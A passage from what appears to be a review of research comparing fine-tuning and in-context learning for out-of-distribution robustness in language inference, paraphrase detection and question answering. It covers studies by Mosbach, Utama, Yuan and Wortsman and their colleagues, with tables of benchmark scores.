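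The averages also cover different numbers of tests. Liu and colleagues averaged over only three inference tests for each training set, one of which was HANS, so each test had more influence than a single dataset has in an average over fifteen question-answering datasets. GPT-3's low scores on some HANS items suggest that a prompted model can rely on word overlap without any training on MNLI.

The choice of models is a weaker explanation, because Liu and colleagues' zero-shot comparison included text-davinci-001 as well as BERT-base. BERT-base is a poor candidate for zero-shot prompting because it is small and was trained to fill gaps rather than continue text. Liu and colleagues did not test in-context learning, so their results don't show whether demonstrations would have raised the prompted models above the trend.

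### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, tested larger prompted models on both inference and question answering. They thought earlier tests were often too easy, so they built a benchmark, BOSS, from datasets that differ more clearly from the training data. It has five tasks, each with one in-distribution dataset and three out-of-distribution datasets. They concluded that fine-tuned models are best on in-distribution data and that large models with in-context learning should be preferred on out-of-distribution data.

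The results for two of the tasks are more mixed than that advice suggests. In the table, T5-base is the small fine-tuned model and T5-3B is a larger one, with 3 billion weights. Text-davinci-003 is a later, more capable GPT-3 model, prompted with demonstrations from MNLI or SQuAD.

| Test | T5-base, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003, in-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 71.2 |
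| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 44.6 | 55.3 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 93.1 | 94.4 | 82.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 51.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |
| NewsQA | 63.8 | 66.4 | 54.8 |
| SearchQA | 37.5 | 34.8 | 69.6 |

On language inference, text-davinci-003 averages 53.2% over the three shifted tests, compared with 51.9% for T5-3B and 45.5% for T5-base. The prompted model's lead is 7.7 points over the fine-tuned T5-base but only 1.3 points over the fine-tuned T5-3B, which may still be much smaller than text-davinci-003.

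On question answering, the prompted model's advantage comes entirely from SearchQA. Without that dataset it averages 56.2, below both T5-base (57.5) and T5-3B (61.9). SearchQA's Jeopardy! questions are about facts that a large model may have learned in pretraining, so it can sometimes answer them without the passage. This would also explain why only some of the larger prompted models had an advantage on SearchQA in Awadalla and colleagues' study. Such a model is more useful on SearchQA, but its advantage there is little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar passages.

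As with AdvGLUE, the choice of ANLI and AdversarialQA as tests probably favours the prompted model. Annotators wrote their examples to fool particular models, including fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa models, and similar fine-tuned models may share those models' weaknesses.

ContractNLI is hard to interpret for a different reason. Scores on it vary so much that a difference of a few points means very little. T5-3B and T0-3B, a related model, both scored exactly 46.29% zero-shot, which suggests that they gave almost every item the same label. Both fine-tuned models in the table scored lower. LLaMA-7B scored 68.2% zero-shot but 19.3% with demonstrations from MNLI.

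Yuan and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness for the prompted models, and their results for fine-tuned models show why that would be difficult for inference. When they plotted out-of-distribution accuracy against MNLI accuracy, the points often formed a V, with out-of-distribution accuracy falling and then recovering as MNLI accuracy rose. They suspect that models of medium ability get better at exploiting word overlap before they get better at the task itself. A prompted model with MNLI accuracy near the bottom of the V could therefore appear robust even if its out-of-distribution accuracy were ordinary. In question answering, they found a pattern closer to the one on DROP, with out-of-distribution accuracy improving slowly at first and faster after a turning point.

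### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated Awadalla and colleagues' comparison with recent models. For language inference, the nearest substitute is *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025). It compares GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on 10,000 SNLI pairs, with the same models before fine-tuning and with RoBERTa and DeBERTa models fine-tuned on all of SNLI. It classes datasets as "challenging" if its GPT-4o-mini baseline scored below 70% on them. This group includes ANLI and WANLI, while MNLI is in the other group.

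| Model | SNLI | Challenging tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 92.6 | 42.6 | 76.9 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned on 10,000 pairs | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, not fine-tuned | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

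The four fine-tuned models have nearly the same SNLI accuracy, so their scores on the other tests can be compared directly, without a fitted line. On the easier tests, their scores are within 5 points of each other, roughly as expected if fine-tuned language models share one trend under mild shifts, as they did in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. On the challenging tests, their scores differ by up to 23 points, so no single function of SNLI accuracy could describe them. A prompted model's effective robustness on those tests would therefore depend heavily on whether the baseline came from models like RoBERTa or models like Gemini.

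It is harder to say why the newer models do better. They are probably much larger, but they were also trained on less than 2% of the SNLI data, and Awadalla and colleagues found that training on fewer examples can mean higher effective robustness. ANLI again puts RoBERTa at a disadvantage.

Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning avoids these problems. On the challenging tests, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 5.1 points and Gemini's by 11.0. Prompting therefore gave better plain out-of-distribution accuracy on these tests, whereas the best prompted model in Awadalla and colleagues' study only matched the best fine-tuned one. On the easier tests, GPT-4o-mini lost 3.4 points after fine-tuning and Gemini gained 2.2.

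*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) compares fine-tuned ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large with zero-shot GPT-4o-mini on versions of SNLI and MNLI that contain emoji, noise or a combination of changes. On MNLI, ELECTRA and GPT-4o-mini start from similar accuracies, 81.5% and 82.6%, but with the combined changes ELECTRA loses 5.4 points and GPT-4o-mini only 1.0. GPT-4o-mini loses 6.3 points under the same changes to SNLI, and the paper concludes that the advantage of prompting is partly "domain-dependent". RoBERTa-large loses 2.6 points on MNLI, more than GPT-4o-mini, but is still well ahead on the altered text, with 88.0% against 81.5%.

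## Comparisons that use the same model for both methods

Early comparisons mostly set a very large prompted model against a much smaller fine-tuned one. Si and colleagues, for example, prompted a version of GPT-3 and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about 500 times as many. A larger model may do better on HANS or PAWS whether it is prompted or fine-tuned, so size is a confound, and we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the gap comes from the method, size or both.

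The gap in accuracy $A$ between a large prompted model and a small fine-tuned one has two parts:

$$A_{\text{large, prompted}} - A_{\text{small, tuned}} = \big(A_{\text{large, prompted}} - A_{\text{large, tuned}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{large, tuned}} - A_{\text{small, tuned}}\big)$$

Si and colleagues compared a large prompted model with smaller fine-tuned ones, so they measured only the sum of two effects: the difference between the methods at equal size and the effect of size among fine-tuned models. Separating the two requires fine-tuning the large model as well.

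The amount of task data and the pretraining text also differed between the two models.

### Seven models and sixteen examples

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed these differences by using the same models for both methods. They chose OPT, a family of models from 2022 that continue text, in seven sizes: 125 million, 350 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 30 billion weights. All seven had learned from the same pretraining data. The experiment went as follows:

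1. **Source data.** For language inference, the team used MNLI and RTE, a smaller dataset with only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. They removed the "neutral" pairs from MNLI so that it had two labels as well. For paraphrase detection they used the Quora pairs.
2. **Examples.** They drew 16 examples at random, with equal numbers for each label, and repeated the draw ten times.
3. **In-context learning.** The 16 examples went into the prompt as demonstrations. The team tried three prompt wordings for inference and two for paraphrases. The model's answer was whichever of the two label words, such as "Yes" and "No", it gave the higher probability.
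4. **Fine-tuning.** They used prompt-based fine-tuning, with "Yes" and "No" as label words and a bare question mark after each pair of sentences. The model passed through its 16 examples 40 times.
5. **Tests.** Each model answered unused items from the source dataset and then a challenge set. After RTE and MNLI this was the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and after the Quora pairs it was PAWS.

Guessing gives 50% on both the lexical-overlap part of HANS and the whole set. The team left out the other two parts because preliminary experiments showed similar trends on them.

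A random set of 16 MNLI pairs usually contains none with complete word overlap, whether the set is used for fine-tuning or in a prompt. Fine-tuning on so few examples therefore avoids one of its usual disadvantages, which makes the experiment a cleaner test of the two methods. However, the experiment is less informative about ordinary fine-tuning on all of MNLI, which includes thousands of pairs with complete overlap.

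### Results at equal size

The table gives the fine-tuned model's average accuracy minus the prompted model's, in percentage points, so positive numbers favour fine-tuning.

| Model size | HANS, examples from RTE | HANS, examples from MNLI | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| 350 million | +1 | 0 | +5 | +7 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 | +8 | +3 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 | +8 | +8 |
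| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 | +1 | −1 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 | 0 | −3 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 | +1 | −6 |

Mosbach and colleagues tested the differences with Welch's t-test, which compares two groups' averages without assuming equal variance, and counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. When both methods used the same model, in-context learning was not significantly better on HANS at any size, so its 2-point lead at 30 billion weights may be due to chance. With examples from RTE, fine-tuning was significantly better at some sizes. In-context learning was significantly better on HANS only when the team compared a large prompted model with a smaller fine-tuned one, as the early studies had done.

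Their results show how misleading that comparison can be. With examples from RTE, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model by 9 points on HANS. It beat the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model by only 2 points, so the other 7 came from the difference in size. With examples from MNLI, the gap between the large prompted model and the small fine-tuned one was 7 points, all due to size.

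Fine-tuning's lead at 6.7 billion weights is less impressive because the prompted model of that size did no better than guessing. The prompted 30-billion model averaged 60.5% on HANS with RTE examples and 56.7% with MNLI examples. Working back from these figures gives about 63% and 60% for the fine-tuned 6.7-billion model, and about 50% in both cases for the prompted one.

Prompted models with up to 6.7 billion weights all scored close to 50% on HANS, although their scores on ordinary test items improved with size. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion weights, those scores rose by about 9 points on RTE and 13 on MNLI. This is evidence against the idea that leaving a model's weights unchanged is enough to keep it from using shortcuts.

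Fine-tuning loses its lead at 30 billion parameters because the prompted models improve and the fine-tuned models get worse. From 13 to 30 billion parameters, the prompted model gained 8 points on HANS with RTE examples, while the fine-tuned model lost 5. With MNLI examples, the prompted model gained 4 points and the fine-tuned model lost 4. If only the prompted models' improvement mattered, one might expect in-context learning to outperform fine-tuning in still larger models. The fine-tuned models' decline is harder to extrapolate, and it depends on how the team chose the final weights.

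The raw drop was also smaller for the fine-tuned model in five of the six comparisons with at least 6.7 billion weights. The exception was the 30-billion model with RTE examples. At 13 billion weights, for instance, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points lower on MNLI and 8 points higher on HANS, so its drop between the two was 11 points smaller.

Results varied a lot between sets of examples, which the averages don't show. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model did well on HANS with only four of the ten sets drawn from MNLI. Its best set gave 72.3%, nearly 16 points above its average. The choice of 16 examples could matter more than the choice between prompting and fine-tuning.

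Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another family of models all trained on the same data. Fine-tuning's lead on HANS was 2 points at 410 million weights, 5 at 1.4 billion, 0 at 2.8 billion, 8 at 6.9 billion and 6 at 12 billion. The team reports that fine-tuning was significantly better at most of these sizes. The main result therefore holds for two model families, though no Pythia model is large enough for a comparison at 30 billion weights.

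The PAWS results are very weak evidence about either method. On the Quora pairs, only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the more common answer, and most prompted models did not beat it either. On PAWS, the baseline is 71.8%, while the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8% and never exceeded 53.3%. If a model cannot do the task on familiar data, testing it on unfamiliar data cannot show how well its ability carries over, so Mosbach and colleagues concentrated on natural language inference.

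### Choosing a checkpoint

Fine-tuning changes the weights with every update, so it produces a series of models. Developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints, and someone then has to choose which checkpoint to use. In-context learning doesn't require this choice because it leaves the weights unchanged.

The choice of checkpoint matters a great deal here because accuracy on HANS fluctuated during training. When Mosbach and colleagues followed individual runs with 128 examples, accuracy in some runs changed abruptly after about 75 updates, so a single run could contain both good and bad checkpoints for HANS.

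The results in the table above come from checkpoints with the best score on ordinary RTE or MNLI items. Mosbach and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoint with the best score on HANS itself:

| Model size | RTE examples, chosen on RTE | RTE examples, chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
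| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

The entries are again the fine-tuned model's accuracy on HANS minus the prompted model's. Choosing the checkpoint by its HANS accuracy raises every entry. Some increase is to be expected, since the highest of several HANS scores can't be lower than the score of a checkpoint chosen another way. Choosing this way also uses the HANS labels, even though HANS is meant to test the model on unfamiliar data.

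At 30 billion weights, prompting and fine-tuning do about equally well on HANS when the team chooses checkpoints on ordinary data, but fine-tuning is clearly ahead when they choose on HANS itself. Choosing on HANS also nearly eliminates the fine-tuned model's decline from 13 to 30 billion weights. The larger model scores 1 point lower than the smaller one when fine-tuned on RTE examples and 2 points higher when fine-tuned on MNLI examples. It had good checkpoints during training, but choosing by RTE and MNLI scores missed them.

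Choosing checkpoints on HANS lowered the three largest models' accuracy on ordinary data (MNLI) by 4 or 5 points. With 16 examples and 30 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS only when the team chose checkpoints on HANS. On MNLI, in-context learning was ahead by 6 or 10 points, depending on how the team chose checkpoints. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at this size, both in and out of distribution, is therefore too strong for 16 examples.

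The simplest rule is to keep the weights from the end of training. This often gave good HANS scores after training on RTE but usually poor ones after training on MNLI.

Developers rarely have thousands of labelled items from the shifted data, and Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who did could make better use of them as training data. They therefore tested how few items are enough to choose a checkpoint. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on three different sets of 128 inference examples and tracked each run's accuracy on 50 random HANS items. Across checkpoints, this accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full test, so 50 items were enough to pick a good checkpoint.

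Fifty items are less useful for fine distinctions. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, an estimate from 50 items has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 points. That is good enough to tell a checkpoint that has started to solve HANS from one that is guessing, and the abrupt changes during training make such large differences common. It would not reliably separate a checkpoint at 60% from one at 65%.

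Fifty labelled items are also more than three times the 16 examples each method received in the main experiment. A fair comparison would let the prompted model benefit from them too, for instance by using them to choose among sets of demonstrations. With the best of the ten MNLI sets, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model scored nearly 16 points above its average on HANS, while choosing checkpoints on HANS raised the fine-tuned model's score by 10. With RTE examples, the gains were about 5 points for prompting and 8 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could therefore lose much of the advantage it gets from this kind of selection if both methods used it.

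### Does the kind of fine-tuning matter?

Mosbach and colleagues used prompt-based fine-tuning in their main experiment. It is the fine-tuning method most similar to in-context learning, because both rely on the model's own word predictions. The researchers compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which adds a new layer, and also combined it with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. LoRA has some of the convenience of prompting, because a developer can keep one copy of the large model and swap in different matrices for each task.

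With 16 RTE examples and checkpoints chosen on HANS, all three versions improved with model size on both RTE and HANS. Prompt-based fine-tuning did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning, and adding LoRA made little difference. This agrees with Awadalla and colleagues' results for question answering, where prompt-based fine-tuning improved robustness but training a small share of the weights did not.

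Fine-tuning can also use more examples than fit in a prompt. When Mosbach and colleagues increased the number of training examples from 16 to as many as 128, the smallest models improved on ordinary items but still did poorly on HANS. Larger models improved on both, even when checkpoints were chosen using ordinary data. Utama and colleagues found in 2021 that RoBERTa-large relied more on shortcuts after training on more examples. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to RoBERTa-large's small size.

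Awadalla and colleagues found that effective robustness fell with more training examples. The larger models' improvement does not necessarily contradict this, because accuracy on shifted data can rise while effective robustness falls.

### What the experiment leaves open

Even the best models in this experiment did poorly on HANS. With checkpoints chosen on HANS, the highest average for any size of fine-tuned OPT model was about 68%. Code-Davinci-002, the GPT-3 model that Si and colleagues prompted, scored roughly 91% on the same part of the test. Mosbach and colleagues compared their results with a GPT-3 score of 75.3%, but that figure covers all three parts of HANS and so understates the gap. GPT-3 is much larger than any OPT model they used, and Code-Davinci-002 is a later, improved version of it. The experiment shows that size can produce the pattern in the early studies, but not how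 a fine-tuned GPT-3 would have compared with a prompted one.

Mosbach and colleagues left GPT-3 out because its developer allowed fine-tuning only through an online service and did not disclose the method. They also left out models with instruction tuning, an additional stage of fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. It would be difficult to tell whether such a model's robustness came from that stage or from the method under test. Excluding these models is sensible in an experiment about methods, but most people who prompt a model today use one with instruction tuning. Such models could benefit much more from a prompt and be harmed more by further training.

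The OPT models can process only 2,048 tokens at once, and 32 RTE examples exceed that limit. The team could therefore use 128 examples for fine-tuning but not for in-context learning. Many current models accept far longer prompts, but more demonstrations would not necessarily help, since the prompted OPT models did not improve consistently with more.

The prompting was also basic. Mosbach and colleagues did not use calibration, which corrects for a model's general preference for certain answers, or chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering. Calibration could matter especially for HANS, where a model that always favors "Yes" or "No" scores 50%. They expect such improvements to help both methods. That seems plausible for calibration but less so for written reasoning, since a model fine-tuned to produce a label immediately has not been trained to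 reason first.

Finally, the PAWS results are uninformative, so the comparison effectively covers one task and one shortcut. The 10,000 HANS items come from only ten sentence templates, so a method could do well by getting a few grammatical constructions right. The paper notes that other challenge sets might lead to different conclusions.

### Later tests on the same model

Comparisons that confound method with model continued after 2023. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tests whether diagrams of sentence meaning help with inference. With text alone, a fine-tuned BERT-base scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, while GPT-4o, prompted without demonstrations, scored 91% and 82%. BERT answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS items, as one would expect of a model that relies on word overlap. The paper compares inputs, not methods, so the difference in models does not affect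 its own conclusions. But anyone who cites these scores as evidence for prompting repeats the early studies' problem of comparing methods across different models.

Some later work does use one model for both methods, though with other tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2 with 7 billion weights on 2,000 to 6,000 examples. They compared it with the original model, which received up to seven demonstrations. The result depended on the task:

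| Task | Training data | Shifted tests | Better on the shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | fine-tuned model |
| Paraphrase detection | PAWS | Quora pairs, STS-B | fine-tuned model |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | SST-2, Yelp | about equal |
| Summarisation | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | original model |
| Writing questions | SocialQA | TweetQA, SciQA | original model |

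Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers more easily because the possible answers stay the same, whereas a good summary of a news article looks different from a good summary of a peer review. Their results extend the case for fine-tuning to a newer model, but they don't show whether fine-tuning helps a model resist shortcuts. The fine-tuned model was trained on PAWS, whose sentence pairs make shared words a poor guide to meaning, and then tested on an easier dataset. Testing resistance to shortcuts would require training on easier data and testing on a challenge set such as PAWS. The fine-tuned model also had hundreds of times as many examples as the prompted one.

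*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* tests newer open models on MNLI and also finds that fine-tuning does better, both within a genre of text and across genres. However, a change of genre is a much milder shift than the one from MNLI to HANS.

A third study points in the opposite direction. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gives models invented facts, either in the prompt or as training data, and tests whether they can draw conclusions from them. One test is reversal, in which a model that has learned that A is B must infer that B is A. When both methods had the same information, in-context learning generalised more flexibly overall, although fine-tuned models managed some reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. Drawing conclusions from new facts is a different ability from ignoring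 a misleading surface feature. A prompted model still has the original statement in its prompt when it answers, while a fine-tuned model has to recover it from its weights.

Stacey and colleagues ran the closest test on instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning on SNLI lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on challenging inference datasets, but the loss varied widely by model and dataset. Gemini fell from 85.1% to 58.8% on a set of entailments that a text implies but doesn't state, and from 92.3% to 75.8% on COPA-NLI, which asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. It lost less than 3 points on WANLI. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.4 points on COPA-NLI but none on the implied entailments.

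Training GPT-4o-mini on more than 5,000 SNLI examples barely changed its average on the challenging datasets, which was 59.7% after 5,000 examples and 59.6% after 10,000 or 20,000. The loss had therefore already occurred within the first 5,000 examples, far more than the 16 to 128 that Mosbach and colleagues used. Both studies could be right, because a little training may teach a weak model the task, while thousands of examples from one source may make a capable model worse at harder versions of it.

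Some of the loss may instead come from skipping written reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the models received three demonstrations that included reasoning. SNLI's training labels have none, so the fine-tuned models probably learned to answer directly. Testing a prompted model that also had to answer directly would help separate this effect from that of anything the models learned about SNLI.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the same-model comparison on HANS or PAWS with current models. The direct evidence on these challenge sets still comes from OPT models released in 2022 and Pythia models released in 2023. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Stacey and colleagues spent about five dollars to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 examples.

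## How fine-tuning loses robustness that the pretrained model had

Fine-tuning on SNLI made GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash worse at the harder inference tests, even though SNLI is an inference dataset. The usual explanation is that the training examples reward a shortcut, and the weight changes that produce the shortcut weaken or override something useful the model learned in pretraining.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

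Of the 2,419 MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, 2,158 support the lexical overlap rule and 261 contradict it. Suppose a model ignores word order and gives all of these pairs the same probability $p$ of entailment. Each supporting pair then pushes the log-odds of entailment up by $1-p$, and each contradicting pair pushes them down by $p$. The total push is

$$2158(1-p) - 261p.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is about +949, so training makes the model more confident that overlap means entailment. The push reaches zero at $p = 2158/2419 \approx 0.89$, where the model answers "entailment" for every such pair. Using grammar to pick out the 261 exceptions would lower the loss further, but only slightly, because they make up just 0.07% of the training set.

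Small training sets contain even fewer exceptions to learn from. A random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs contains about nine with complete overlap, and only about one of those contradicts the rule. A model trained on such a sample probably learns the shortcut mostly from pairs with partial overlap, which are much more common.

### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested whether a pretrained model resists the overlap shortcut better before prompt-based fine-tuning than after it. They first tested RoBERTa-large without any training, using the gap-filling prompts of Gao and colleagues. They then fine-tuned it with prompts on 16 to 512 examples per label, using five random samples at each size and taking the median score.

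They trained models on MNLI, the Quora pairs and SNLI, and tested each one on a matching challenge set. For SNLI this was the Scramble Test, which contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The last column of the table gives results for a modified training method described below.

| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, 512 per label | Fine-tuned with penalty |
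|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| Quora pairs (F1) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| PAWS (F1) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 33 points on MNLI and lowered it by 8 on HANS. The change within HANS was much larger than the average suggests. On lexical-overlap items, accuracy dropped below 10% where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer and reached 100% where the rule gives the right one.

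The result holds for other prompts and models. Fine-tuning lowered HANS accuracy from 61–62% to 53–56% with three other prompts, and from 55–58% to about 50% for RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT. Training length mattered little. With 512 examples per label, accuracy on the items that oppose the shortcut dropped almost immediately and then levelled off, whether the model passed through the examples once or nine times. Utama and colleagues therefore attribute the loss mainly to the number of examples. This fits the decline in effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues saw with larger SQuAD samples.

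However, the zero-shot model's 51.1% on MNLI is a poor score, and few people would accept a 33-point loss on ordinary data to keep 8 points on HANS. Still, its 62.6% on HANS is well above chance, so RoBERTa could tell some of the pairs apart before it was trained on any labelled examples.

The PAWS scores are harder to interpret because Utama and colleagues report them as F1, but they look more like plain accuracies. F1 here combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of true paraphrases that the model finds. If 31% of the pairs are paraphrases, a program that always answers "paraphrase" has an F1 of about 48 and an accuracy of 31%. A model that relies on word overlap should score close to that program, and the fine-tuned model's 29.6 is close to the program's accuracy but far below its F1. If the scores are accuracies, the zero-shot score of 51.8 is about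 as good as random guessing, and fine-tuning would have replaced guessing with a wrong rule rather than removed much ability.

### A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights

Utama and colleagues regard the loss on challenge sets as a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task gets worse at the first. Their remedy keeps the weights close to where pretraining left them. In place of the ordinary task loss, training minimises

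$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

- $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct labels high probability.
- $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$ and $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value, so the sum is the squared distance that the weights have moved.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The team used 5,000.
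- $\alpha$ divides the emphasis between the two terms and changes during training.

The penalty pulls each weight back with a force of $(1-\alpha)\lambda(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)$. This is zero at the start and grows in proportion to the distance. At step $t$ the balance is

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.01(t - t_0)}},$$

where $t_0$ lies 60% of the way through training. Well before $t_0$ the task loss counts for little and the weights hardly move. At $t_0$ the two terms have equal emphasis, and 300 steps later $\alpha$ is about 0.95, so the task loss dominates.

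The method simplifies elastic weight consolidation, an older method that protects each weight according to how much it mattered for the original task. Estimating each weight's importance requires samples of the original data. Utama and colleagues protect all weights equally, so they need no pretraining text.

With the penalty, the model recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy on HANS and about a third of the losses on PAWS and the Scramble Test. The penalty lowered performance by 1.6 points on MNLI and by less on the other two training tasks. It doesn't refer to word overlap, so the improvement on three different challenge sets is decent evidence that distance from the pretrained weights matters.

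The team's other experiments make it less likely that the penalty works only because the model learns MNLI less thoroughly. When they froze the lowest 12 layers, the model scored 83.5% on MNLI, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, but only 54.3% on HANS. Freezing 18 layers raised HANS accuracy to 61.6%, but it reduced MNLI accuracy to 76.5% and worsened the Scramble Test score to 45.3%.

### Is it really forgetting?

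*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* shows when the loss happens in image classifiers by testing them after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some were pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of 300 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. Classifiers that started from random weights had no notable effective robustness at any point.

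Larger models and larger, more varied pretraining datasets produced higher peaks. At its peak, the best model also correctly classified 237 of the images that every standard classifier got wrong, or about 10% of them. The research team looked through these 237 images and found no common pattern.

Unlike RoBERTa, which got worse on HANS, these classifiers became more accurate on both ImageNet and the shifted images, but their accuracy on the shifted images rose more slowly than the baseline predicts. Part of the decline in effective robustness may also come from how it is measured. Early in fine-tuning, the model has mostly seen JFT, so ImageNet is less in-distribution for it, and Shi and colleagues showed that this inflates effective robustness. The inflation would disappear as the model adapted to ImageNet.

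The same paper also tested the forgetting explanation. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, an ImageNet model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63% but did not raise the model's effective robustness on the shifted version of CIFAR-10. So a model can keep most of its accuracy on its original task and still lose robustness on the new one. Forgetting may not explain what happened to RoBERTa either. The fine-tuned model might still represent who did what to whom, but give that less influence on its answer than word overlap.

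Fine-tuning can also affect robustness to shifted data and robustness to deliberate attacks differently. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an image model in seven ways, including LoRA, and tested it every 50 steps early in training. On one dataset, accuracy on images with small adversarial pixel changes peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. Accuracy on images in other styles, such as sketches, closely followed ordinary accuracy.

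### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simpler way to stay near the pretrained model. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in the ordinary way and then mixed its new weights $\theta_1$ with the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = (1-m)\,\theta_0 + m\,\theta_1.$$

Setting $m = 0$ gives the zero-shot model, and setting $m = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. At $m = 0.5$, every weight is halfway between its values in those two models. The mixture is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original.

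| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures) | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A (images that fooled a classifier) | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Average of the five shifted tests | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

Here fine-tuning lowered plain accuracy on the shifted tests by 4.8 points on average, so the loss can't be an artefact of the effective robustness measure. The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the kind of shift. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet, and fell on the four tests that look less like it. The halfway model beat both other models on all six tests.

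Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless network. It works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot model, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. The two models also make different mistakes. In a simpler version, where only the last layer changed, the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident on most shifted images, so the combined prediction tended to follow whichever model was more reliable.

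Wortsman and colleagues also tried a penalty on squared distance like the one for RoBERTa, without the changing $\alpha$, but no strength of the penalty matched the best mixtures. In their experiments, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on the shifted tests differed by as much as 8 points. Someone who checks only in-distribution accuracy could therefore miss a large difference in robustness.

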